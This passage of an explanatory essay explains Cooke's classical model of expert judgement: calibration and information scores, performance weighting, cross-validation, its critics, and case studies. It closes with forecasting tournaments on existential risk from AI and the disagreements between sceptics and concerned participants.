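Colson and Cooke explain the idea with a simpler test that only counts misses. On ten questions, a calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing at least three, a 1% chance of missing at least four and a 0.2% chance of missing at least five. The full score also depends on how the true values were spread across the expert's four ranges. An expert with three misses would score 0.31 if the split were 2, 4, 3, 1, but 0.06 if it were 3, 4, 3, 0, because all three misses would then be on the same side.

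Having too many true values on one side of the medians can lower the score even when they all fall inside the 90% ranges. Cooke and Goossens describe a Dutch property study whose 16 seeds were office rents in four cities over four quarters. An equal-weight average of the five experts' distributions scored 0.056, because only four of the 16 rents were above its medians. That score corresponds to all 16 rents falling inside the 90% ranges, with 12 below the median and four above. The best-calibrated expert scored 0.33, although the average's medians were slightly closer to the true rents.

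### How much a calibration score can show

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between good scores. The experts in the first and fourth rows of the table could have given identical 5th and 95th percentiles and differed only on four medians. In their example, the expert who scored 0.39 got those four medians exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so that expert ended up with six answers in the second interval and two in the third. Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated. They would treat any score above about 0.05 as good and not rank experts finely above that level.

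In the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that 87 experts scored above 0.05 and 233 did not. More than half scored below 0.005. Hanea and Nane also report that 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05. Hanea and Nane date their studies to before 2006, but their figures match Colson and Cooke's so closely that both may describe the same data.

The 0.05 threshold is approximate, because the chi-square distribution describes the statistic accurately only when there are many seeds. Hanea and Nane simulated calibrated experts and found that the statistic's distribution was quite different from the chi-square at ten seeds but close to it at 100, which is more seeds than any real panel could answer. The error at the threshold is fairly small, though. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which 2.9% of calibrated experts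 scored below 0.05 on ten independent seeds, when 5% should have.

The score also depends on the number of seeds, M, because the statistic is proportional to M. An expert with shares (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.39 on 10 seeds, 0.11 on 20 and 0.008 on 40. This is reasonable, since a mismatch that persists over 40 questions is much less likely to be luck. But it means that scores from panels with different numbers of seeds aren't directly comparable. To compare two panels, Cooke and Goossens keep each expert's observed shares but set M for both panels to the smaller of the two seed counts.

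A more serious problem is that the formula treats every seed as independent evidence, which may be wrong for the office rents. If the whole Dutch office market did worse than expected that year, rents in all four cities would have come in low. That one surprise could have put most of the 16 answers below an expert's medians, even if the expert's range for each city was right given what anyone knew beforehand. If the 16 rents carried only as much information as eight independent questions, the average's score would rise from 0.056 to about 0.29.

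In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) answers that independence is something the client wants from the experts, not an assumption about what they believe. An expert who sees the first few true values all fall outside the stated intervals, and then widens the rest, is learning from the test, and the client wants experts who don't need to. This argument works for overconfidence, which experts could have corrected beforehand, but less well for errors with a common cause, such as a market slump. Calleo shows mathematically that even an ideal expert, whose distribution for each quantity is exactly right, will tend to err in the same direction on quantities that share a cause.

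Calleo's simulations show how large the effect can be. He scattered seed questions over a map on which neighbouring answers tended to deviate together, then scored panels of six perfectly calibrated experts. The table gives the share of experts who scored below 0.05. That share should be 5%.

| Number of seeds | Independent seeds | Most strongly dependent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
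| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% |

Adding seeds from the same map makes the problem worse, because they largely repeat information from the existing ones, but the formula counts each as independent. In Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent seeds. The advice to use at least 15 seeds therefore helps much less if they all come from one source. Hanea and Nane also advise making seeds as diverse as possible.

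Dependence between seeds probably doesn't explain most of the low scores in real studies. Even with strong dependence, about 14% of the calibrated experts in Calleo's simulation scored below 0.05 on ten seeds, compared with 73% in actual panels. Real seeds could be more dependent than the simulated ones, but widespread overconfidence is the more likely explanation. For an individual expert who scores 0.03, though, there is a serious possibility that a single surprise affected several seeds.

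Calleo's simplest correction is to estimate how many independent questions the seeds are equivalent to and use that number as M. For three social science studies, he estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent questions. Analysts have sometimes made a similar adjustment by judgement. In a study of flood defences, several of the 47 seed outcomes came from the same measuring stations, and Cooke and Goossens used an effective number of ten.

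No correction can fully settle whether a particular expert was biased or unlucky. If the true values are all lower than the expert expected, the expert may habitually guess too high, or a shared cause may have lowered all the values, and one set of answers can't show which. Calleo's estimates and his conclusions about individual experts also depend on which seed questions the analyst regards as similar.

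### The information score

Experts could get a good calibration score on many questions by giving very wide intervals, provided that the true values fell in the right proportions. The information score separates them from experts who are equally well calibrated but more precise. It measures how far an expert's distribution differs from an even spread over the intrinsic range:

information = Σ p ln(p/r)

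Here p is the probability that the expert gives each interval, and r is the fraction of the intrinsic range that the interval covers. For the expert who answered 5, 15 and 25 on a range from 0 to 100, the four intervals cover 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75 of the range. The first contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.05), which is zero. Each middle interval contributes 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10), or 0.68, and the last contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.75), or −0.14. The total is about 1.2.

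An expert who answered 5, 50 and 95 would score zero, because those are the percentiles of an even spread. The score has no upper limit. Hanea and Nane found that experts' scores in past studies, averaged over the seeds, ranged from 0.25 to 3.81, with half above 1.47.

A high score does not always mean a narrow interval. Hanea and Nane compare these experts on the same 0 to 100 range:

| Three percentiles | Width of 90% interval | Information score |
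|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 | 20 | 1.14 |
| 15, 17, 75 | 60 | 1.15 |
| 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 0.55 |

The second expert's interval is three times as wide as the first's, but their information scores are almost equal because the second put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. Judging information by interval width would therefore underrate the second expert.

The information score does not depend on the true value, except that on a seed question the true value can widen the intrinsic range. The analyst can therefore calculate information for target questions too, but experts can also raise their information scores just by moving their percentiles closer together. For this reason, a high information score is useful only if the expert is also well calibrated.

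The tiny adjustment for experts who give 0% as their 5th percentile can also raise the information score substantially. On a fixed range from 0 to 100, moving the 5th percentile from 0 to 10⁻⁸ creates a very narrow first interval that holds 5% of the probability. That interval alone adds about 1.0 to the score, nearly as much as the total score of the expert who answered 40, 50 and 60. Cooke and Goossens describe the information score as insensitive to the tails of a distribution, which is usually true, but analysts could run into this exception when they ask for percentages close to zero.

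An expert's information score also depends on the rest of the panel, because the most extreme answers set the intrinsic range. In the plume example, with the range cut off at zero, A scores about 2.2 and B about 4.3. Without C, whose interval ran from 20 to 3,000 metres, the range would have been 125 to 425 metres, and the same answers would have scored about 0.08 for A and about 2.1 for B.

C also changes how A and B compare. B is about twice as informative as A when C is on the panel, and about 26 times as informative when C is not. Averaging over many questions would reduce the effect of one strange answer, but not the effect of a colleague who gives very wide intervals throughout. Cooke and Goossens therefore advise against comparing information scores across studies. Calibration scores don't have this problem because they depend only on an expert's own percentiles and the true values.

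## Turning scores into weights, and whether weighting helps

The classical model multiplies each expert's two scores on the seed questions to get that expert's weight. It then uses the weights to average the experts' distributions into a single distribution for each target question.

### From two scores to one weight

The analyst first chooses a cutoff for the calibration score. For an expert at or above the cutoff,

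combined score = calibration score × information score

and for an expert below it, the combined score is zero. An expert's weight is their combined score as a share of the panel's total.

Suppose the three experts from the plume example have answered ten seed questions, and each one's average information score equals their information score on the plume question. B's narrow ranges missed six of the ten answers, A's missed two, and C's very wide ranges missed none. The cutoff is low enough to keep all three.

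| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Combined score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 77% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 4.3 | 0.008 | 0.7% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 22% |

B is about twice as informative as A but gets less than a hundredth of A's weight. Calibration also dominates the weights in real panels, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that the best and worst calibration scores on a panel generally differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

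Information mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are both reasonably well calibrated. C has a slightly better calibration score than A, but A is five times as informative and gets more than three times C's weight. C still gets about 30 times B's weight, despite giving such wide ranges.

The combined distribution is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Expert A gives a 42% chance that the plume is wider than 260 metres, B gives 5% and C gives 67%. The weighted average is 47%, compared with 38% with equal weights.

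The weights in the table are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Item weights vary, because the analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score for that question alone. Experts who feel unsure about a question can then reduce their influence on it by giving a wide range. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that item weights are more common in practice.

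### Choosing the cutoff

De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, describes three common ways to choose the cutoff. The analyst can set it below every expert's score, so that all the experts count, or use a conventional threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.01. The third option is to optimise the cutoff by trying each possible value, scoring each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the combination with the highest combined score.

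In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 removes B and changes very little. A cutoff of 0.5 also removes A, so the panel's answers are C's.

Optimising the weights often leaves just one expert. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the optimised item weights reproduced the best expert's answers. These 12 included the two largest panels, which had 20 and 21 members.

The cutoff also has a theoretical purpose. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Colson and Cooke say that the combined score, with a cutoff, is asymptotically strictly proper, meaning it rewards honesty in this way over a long run of seeds. As the seeds accumulate, an overconfident expert's calibration score falls towards zero. Once it drops below the cutoff, the expert gets no weight, however high their information score.

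With only ten seed questions, an expert who gave slightly narrower ranges than they believed might gain more in information than they lost in calibration. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only over a long run of questions. It probably matters little in practice, since most experts are overconfident anyway.

### How an expert with no weight can change the answer

An expert below the cutoff gets zero weight but may still affect the weighted average. In the formulas de Nooy gives, the intrinsic range for each question covers every expert's percentiles, including those of experts with zero weight.

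Suppose now that A and B are equally well calibrated, C falls below the cutoff, and the analyst uses item weights. If C's percentiles help set the range, A gets 33% of the weight on the plume question and B gets 67%. If the analyst drops C before setting the range, A gets 4% and B gets 96%.

C's answers also stretch the tails of the other experts' distributions. A gave a 5% chance that the plume was wider than 400 metres, without saying how much wider. The model spreads that 5% up to the top of the intrinsic range, which is about 3,300 metres with C on the panel and 425 metres without. Including C therefore raises A's 99th percentile from about 420 metres to about 2,700, although A's answers are the same. Anyone who plans to use the extreme tail of a combined distribution should check how much of it comes from the analyst's choice of range.

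### Averaging distributions or averaging percentiles

The classical model averages distributions, while IDEA's usual shortcut of averaging the experts' bounds and best guesses amounts to averaging percentiles.

Cooke and colleagues give an example in which one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives an interval from 5 to 6. If the experts' medians are 0.5 and 10.5, averaging their distributions instead gives a 90% interval from about 0.05 to 10.95, with almost all the probability near the two ends. The chance of a value between 5 and 6 is then less than half a percent.

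Averaging distributions adds width, which helps if the individual experts are overconfident, as most are, but would make the result too vague if they were already cautious.

The averaging method can also change the best estimate. Cooke and colleagues give an example with two skewed distributions whose medians are 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the averaged distribution is 3. For very small probabilities, the choice of average can matter much more.

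Results from real panels support averaging distributions rather than percentiles. Colson and Cooke report that equally weighted averages of percentiles scored below 0.05 on calibration in 18 of the 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine of them. In their results, equally weighted averages of distributions scored below 0.05 in only one study.

Researchers who helped develop IDEA reached a similar conclusion in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), which returned to the eight groups from the Great Barrier Reef study. The typical group's 90% intervals contained the truth on 77% of the questions when percentiles were averaged, and on 85% when distributions were averaged.

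Part of the shortfall came from an adjustment to the experts' answers. The team had changed lower bounds of zero to 0.00001 to suit the classical model, but the true answer to two of the questions was zero, so even an expert who had included zero counted as having missed it. After the team corrected for this, averaged distributions typically reached 90%, while averaged percentiles stayed at 76%.

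### Does weighting help on new questions?

According to Cooke and colleagues, only 133 of the 516 experts in 49 studies since 2006 had calibration scores above 0.05. Most panels had one or two such experts. This seems a strong reason to identify and rely on them, although an equally weighted average of distributions is usually well calibrated even when most of the experts are not. Performance weighting therefore has to improve on a fairly good alternative.

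In 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence that weighting helps, because the weights and cutoff are chosen to score well on those same questions. The target questions would provide a real test, but their answers rarely become known.

The usual substitute is cross-validation, in which the analyst calculates the weights from some of the seeds and scores both combinations on the rest. With ten seeds, Colson and Cooke calculate the weights from eight and test them on the other two, then average the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

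Performance weighting won this test in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues found that it won in 42 of the 49 studies in the later set. If the two methods were equally good and the studies were independent, performance weighting would win at least 42 of the 49 about once in 5.5 million times.

Performance weighting had a much smaller advantage over equal weighting in cross-validation than on the original seeds. In the 33 studies, its combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting when the analysts tested both on all the seeds, but 1.4 times in cross-validation. In the 49 studies, it was 1.6 times as high.

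All of this advantage came from higher information scores. Across the 49 studies, performance weighting had an average calibration score of 0.43 in cross-validation, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In the 33 studies, performance weighting roughly doubled the information score. Doubling the information score while losing a fifth of the calibration score gives a ratio of about 1.6, which matches the overall result.

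So performance weighting gives considerably narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the estimates are for. The combined score stays the same if information doubles and the calibration score halves. A firm choosing between investments might accept that trade-off, but a regulator worried about a rare disaster might prefer the wider range.

Cross-validation also measures calibration crudely. With two test questions, a combination scores 0.94 if both answers fall inside its 90% intervals on opposite sides of the median. It scores 0.36 if both fall inside on the same side, and 0.19 if one falls outside and the other falls inside on the same side of the median. Averaging over 45 splits helps less than averaging over 45 independent tests would, because the splits reuse the same ten questions.

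The benefit of performance weighting depended mostly on whether the panel included an excellent expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting in cross-validation, compared with 1.2 times when the best score was lower. Colson and Cooke found no clear relationship between the benefit and the number of experts or seed questions.

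For some panels, equal weighting did better than performance weighting. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weighting scored 0.61 and equal weighting 0.36 on the full set of seeds. But equal weighting did better in cross-validation, however many seeds the analysts used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might use equal weights in such cases. This is sensible, but it requires analysts to run the cross-validation before they decide, and to say beforehand that they will follow it.

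The tests have two further limits. Colson and Cooke cross-validated only global weights, because these were easier to program, although most studies use item weights. Each split also produces its own set of weights, which may differ greatly from the set the study finally uses. On an ice-sheet panel of 20, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to one across splits. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate the particular combination a client receives.

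### Are the differences between experts just luck?

With ten seed questions, some experts will score better than others by chance. Cooke and colleagues use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the claim that chance explains all the differences in scores. They test it by shuffling answers among the experts on each panel.

For a panel of 15 experts and ten seed questions, the analyst creates an artificial expert by randomly picking one real expert's answer to each question. The analyst builds a second from the remaining answers, and continues until there are 15. The analyst then scores this scrambled panel and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. If the real experts' scores differed only by luck, the real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

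In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than the median for its scrambled versions. It was above the 95th percentile in 20 studies, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. In a real panel, the misses tend to be concentrated among overconfident experts. Scrambling spreads them across everyone, so fewer people score well.

Cooke and colleagues estimate that if they rejected the hypothesis of interchangeable experts for all 49 panels, they would be wrong about 10 or 11. So the experts may be more or less interchangeable on perhaps a fifth of panels.

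This is good evidence that experts differ in how they answer a given set of seeds, but it doesn't settle whether weighting is wise. You could believe that some experts are much better than others and still choose equal weights, because ten seeds may not identify the better ones reliably enough. So rejecting the random expert hypothesis doesn't mean rejecting equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does because equal weighting assumes the hypothesis.

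A consistent difference between experts may also reflect a shared surprise, such as a slump that lowers all 16 Dutch office rents. An expert who was pessimistic about property would do well on all 16 questions, and the scrambling test would make a single lucky guess look like lasting skill. The test is therefore most convincing when the seed questions are varied.

### The critics and Cooke's replies

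In 2008, Robert Clemen asked how well performance weighting works on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they increased the number to 40.

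Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin and two experts. Expert 1 gives heads a probability of 0.8, and Expert 2 gives heads 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combined probability of tails is 0.5.

If one of the tails is removed, Expert 1 has done better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of Expert 2. The combined probability of tails falls to 0.32, but the combination has to predict the missing tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over ten tosses, the combination appears about 100 times worse than with all the data.

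The bias is real, but the example is extreme, since the experts are equally bad and equal weights are correct. It also shows a weakness in performance weighting, because a single toss changed the weights from equal to four to one. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one seed can change a real expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Setting aside two of ten seeds should produce some of the same bias, so their own tests may slightly understate the benefit of weighting.

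Cooke's second reply concerns software. Colson and Cooke found that Lin and Cheng's figures differed greatly from those Cooke and Goossens had published for the same studies. Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against Excalibur. Only the program by Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani has passed such a check, and even that program contained some minor errors when they published their results in 2014.

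Eggstaff's team tried every possible way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 45 of them. The true value was also closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of some 75 million predictions. Those predictions all came from the same 62 studies and overlapped heavily, so they are far weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Colson and Cooke removed duplicated and subdivided studies from this set and added their own 33. Performance weighting did better in 54 of the resulting 73 studies.

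A deeper disagreement is about how to score experts. Some critics, following Robert Winkler, would score each answer separately with a proper scoring rule and add up the results. Cooke objects that such a total cannot show that a forecaster was badly calibrated, because someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. This is true of the total on its own, but critics can compare forecasters, and after 100 heads anyone who had leaned towards heads would have a better total.

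Cooke and colleagues also complain that their opponents, including Winkler and three co-authors (2018), need only raise doubts and never have to prove that experts are interchangeable. The complaint is partly fair, but equal weighting takes less work, needs no seed questions and is usually well calibrated, so it is reasonable to expect stronger evidence for performance weighting.

Researchers with a stake in the method ran some of these tests. Cooke co-wrote the two largest recent analyses, and Mazzuchi worked on both the 2014 study and the 2019 one. They used public data and a program that others can check, which reduces the concern about bias, but a large replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more useful than another analysis from the same group.

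Colson and Cooke cite the IARPA tournament as further support. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, relied on superforecasters, people it had selected for their outstanding records, and so effectively gave no weight to 98% of its participants. The result shows that selecting people by performance can work very well when there are hundreds of resolved questions, but it is weaker evidence for a panel with only ten.

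Hemming and colleagues, who are outside Cooke's group, ran a smaller test on the reef data. They found that performance weighting left the typical group's calibration score almost unchanged but raised its information score from 1.14 to about 1.6 with an optimised cutoff. They scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new questions. They conclude that weighting can help but that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will.

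### The Australian defence study

One study used IDEA and the classical model together, which makes it possible to compare the contributions of averaging, weighting and discussion. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe how the Australian Department of Defence estimated future losses of an aircraft codenamed Skua, which its forces had never flown. Experts considered how many aircraft Australia would lose if a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size had lost a given number to a cause such as inexperienced crews.

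The department asked 17 target questions of this kind and 15 seed questions, one of which the team later dropped as a duplicate. The experts answered by email, discussed their answers at one of two workshops and then answered again. Of the 20 experts who finished, 11 had looked up or already knew the source of at least one seed. Some had misread the instructions and thought the links they were supposed to avoid were background reading. The team could score only the other nine, all of whom were men.

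Before discussion, the typical expert's 90% intervals contained the true value for 5 of 14 seed questions, or 36%. Only one of the nine experts had a calibration score above 0.05.

Equal weighting made the largest difference. The average of the nine distributions contained the truth on 13 of the 14 seeds and had a better calibration score than any individual expert. But its intervals were wider, typically covering 63% of the range of answers, twice as much as the typical expert's.

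| Combination | Seeds inside the 90% interval | Calibration | Information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, before discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights, before discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.66 | 0.84 to 1.07 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Equal weights, after discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

The team tried four versions of performance weighting. With each version, the intervals still contained the true value for 13 seed questions, and they were narrower by 8% to 18% of the range. The calibration score rose only because the number of true values on each side of the median changed.

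Discussion mainly helped the individual experts. Eight of the nine improved their calibration, and their ranges typically contained the true value on two or three more seed questions. Seven moved their best guesses closer to the true values. Six of the nine still had calibration scores below 0.05. The equally weighted average had less room to improve because averaging had already corrected most of the overconfidence.

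All four versions of performance weighting had lower combined scores after discussion than before it. Item weights still beat equal weights, but global weights did not. This is a poor result for global weighting because the team tested it on the same seeds it had used to set the weights, which should have given it an advantage.

Hemming and colleagues suggest that departments with little time should at least average several people's answers, since this was far better than relying on one expert. Their evidence comes from nine people and 14 questions, but it agrees with the larger studies, in which averaging distributions corrects most of the overconfidence and performance weighting then narrows the result.

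The study also shows how easily experts can treat seeds and targets differently. After discussion, the experts' distributions became less informative on the seeds, but seven of the nine experts gave narrower ranges on the targets. The team thinks the wording was responsible, because the targets gave experts a number of lost aircraft to start from, while most of the seeds had originally asked for ratios.

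## Whether the experts can share the evidence

Experts on a panel can start with different facts, but each must be able to see what the others know and judge how much weight to give it. IDEA includes a discussion round because experts usually know different things, and they would gain little from talking if they didn't. In the Rotterdam workshop on replication, participants could check remarks about the paper they all had, but not remarks about a colleague's own data.

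The classical model depends less on whether experts can share evidence, since an analyst can score and weight experts who never meet. But weighting does not pass information between them, so the best expert may still lack a fact that only a colleague knows.

### Earthquakes and volcanoes

Earthquake specialists have some of the most thorough arrangements for sharing evidence. In the 1980s, two large American studies reached very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) attributed much of the difference to procedure, and in 1997 published guidance on how to run such studies.

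In the fuller versions of the SSHAC procedure, the organisers compile one database and give it to every expert. The experts review the data at the first workshop. At the second, scientists who favour particular models argue for them and take questions. The experts then make their own assessments, and at the third workshop they defend these assessments and see how each choice affects the result. They have to weigh every credible model, including any they have opposed in print. They don't need to agree, because the aim is a distribution that covers the range of interpretations an informed specialist could defend.

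In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy took much the same approach at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in Nevada where it planned to bury nuclear waste. Because there are small, young volcanoes nearby, ten specialists estimated the yearly probability that rising magma would cut through the repository. Their combined mean was about 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% range of roughly 0.05 to 5 in 100 million.

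This roughly hundredfold range includes each expert's own uncertainty as well as the differences between experts. They disagreed, for example, about which past eruptions to count and how well the locations of old vents predict where new ones will open. The range is wide even though the experts shared the data, but a reviewer can trace it to specific choices about that data.

### What gets in the way

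Forecasters of technological catastrophe have no such database. Some of the evidence is secret or belongs to a company, and some would be dangerous to publish. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant who thought that a clever combination of existing methods could lead to superintelligent AI, but who was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail" in a relatively public setting. This caution may have been responsible, but it meant the other participants couldn't check the claim.

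In theory, experts could get round secrecy by exchanging only their probabilities. If a colleague reads a classified report and moves from 1% to 10%, the others can infer that the report was alarming. Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this idea. If rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them, then their current probabilities must also be the same.

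Real panels are unlikely to meet these conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to share honest probabilities. If an expert can't show colleagues a report, they can't check whether he read it correctly.

Experts can easily share evidence that is mostly argument, because anyone can read it, but they may still disagree about how far it should move a probability. The mismatched sample size in Rotterdam changed people's estimates because they agreed on what such a mismatch meant. Experts have no such agreement about how much weight to give a chain of reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

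Experts with different background theories can also draw opposite conclusions from the same observation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 people how their estimate of AI risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Seeing the same growth figure could therefore increase the panel's disagreement.

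The last obstacle is that experts may agree because they share sources or because the organisers chose people who were already worried. Averaging removes errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If the errors of every pair of experts have a correlation of r, the average of n equally reliable experts is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With 11 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two, and adding more experts can never bring it above two.

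In IDEA's geopolitical tournament, discussion barely changed the correlation between members' answers, so the choice of members may matter more than their discussion. Specialists may share errors because people who think a danger is negligible seldom build a career on studying it. Superforecasters may share errors too, for example if they all rely heavily on how often similar events have happened before.

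### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get 89 experts and 80 superforecasters to share their evidence in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the two groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who worked on existential risk in general.

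The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. The organisers offered incentives for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to share what they knew.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

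| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also gave higher probabilities for other causes, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much larger for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who would update methodically on each clue about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the strongest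 believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only over the long range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The second finding is what you would expect of people who mostly talk to others who share their worries. The first is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the next eighty, whether or not the fear is justified.

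Neither group had an obviously better record that the other should have deferred to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two performed about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### A second attempt, with 22 people

Some critics blamed the discussion. Scott Alexander argued in *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of debate, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who saw engagement fall as the tournament went on, and another who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

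In April and May 2023, before Alexander wrote this in July, the institute had run an eight-week follow-up project that bears on these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning or their cooperative manner. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute expected them to give a probability above 10%, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community.

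Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics also had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. This answers the complaint that they had not heard the case for concern. It also makes the project a better test of whether that case persuades sceptics than of whether the sceptics' arguments persuade others.

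The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Probability of existential catastrophe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
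| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates showed no clear movement, as their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate may explain little of this change. Three of the six attributed it to the attention that governments and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI's recent release of GPT-4. Only one cited what sounds like shared evidence, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

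### What the two sides disagreed about

Although their headline numbers differed, the groups agreed more closely on some other questions. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of mental work (a median of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). They also gave similar probabilities that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years (a median of 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned). Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

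Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics' median probability of severe harm before 2100 was 7.6%, and the concerned group's was 35%. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting AI to use. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development.

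They also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap, because the median probabilities were still 1% and 32% for an AI-caused disaster that killed more than 60% of humanity.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi suggested that the two sides were doing similar sums from opposite starting points. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, the concerned group listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and each multiplied the probabilities on its list. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second a 3% chance of survival, and the arithmetic alone is no reason to start with one list rather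 than the other.

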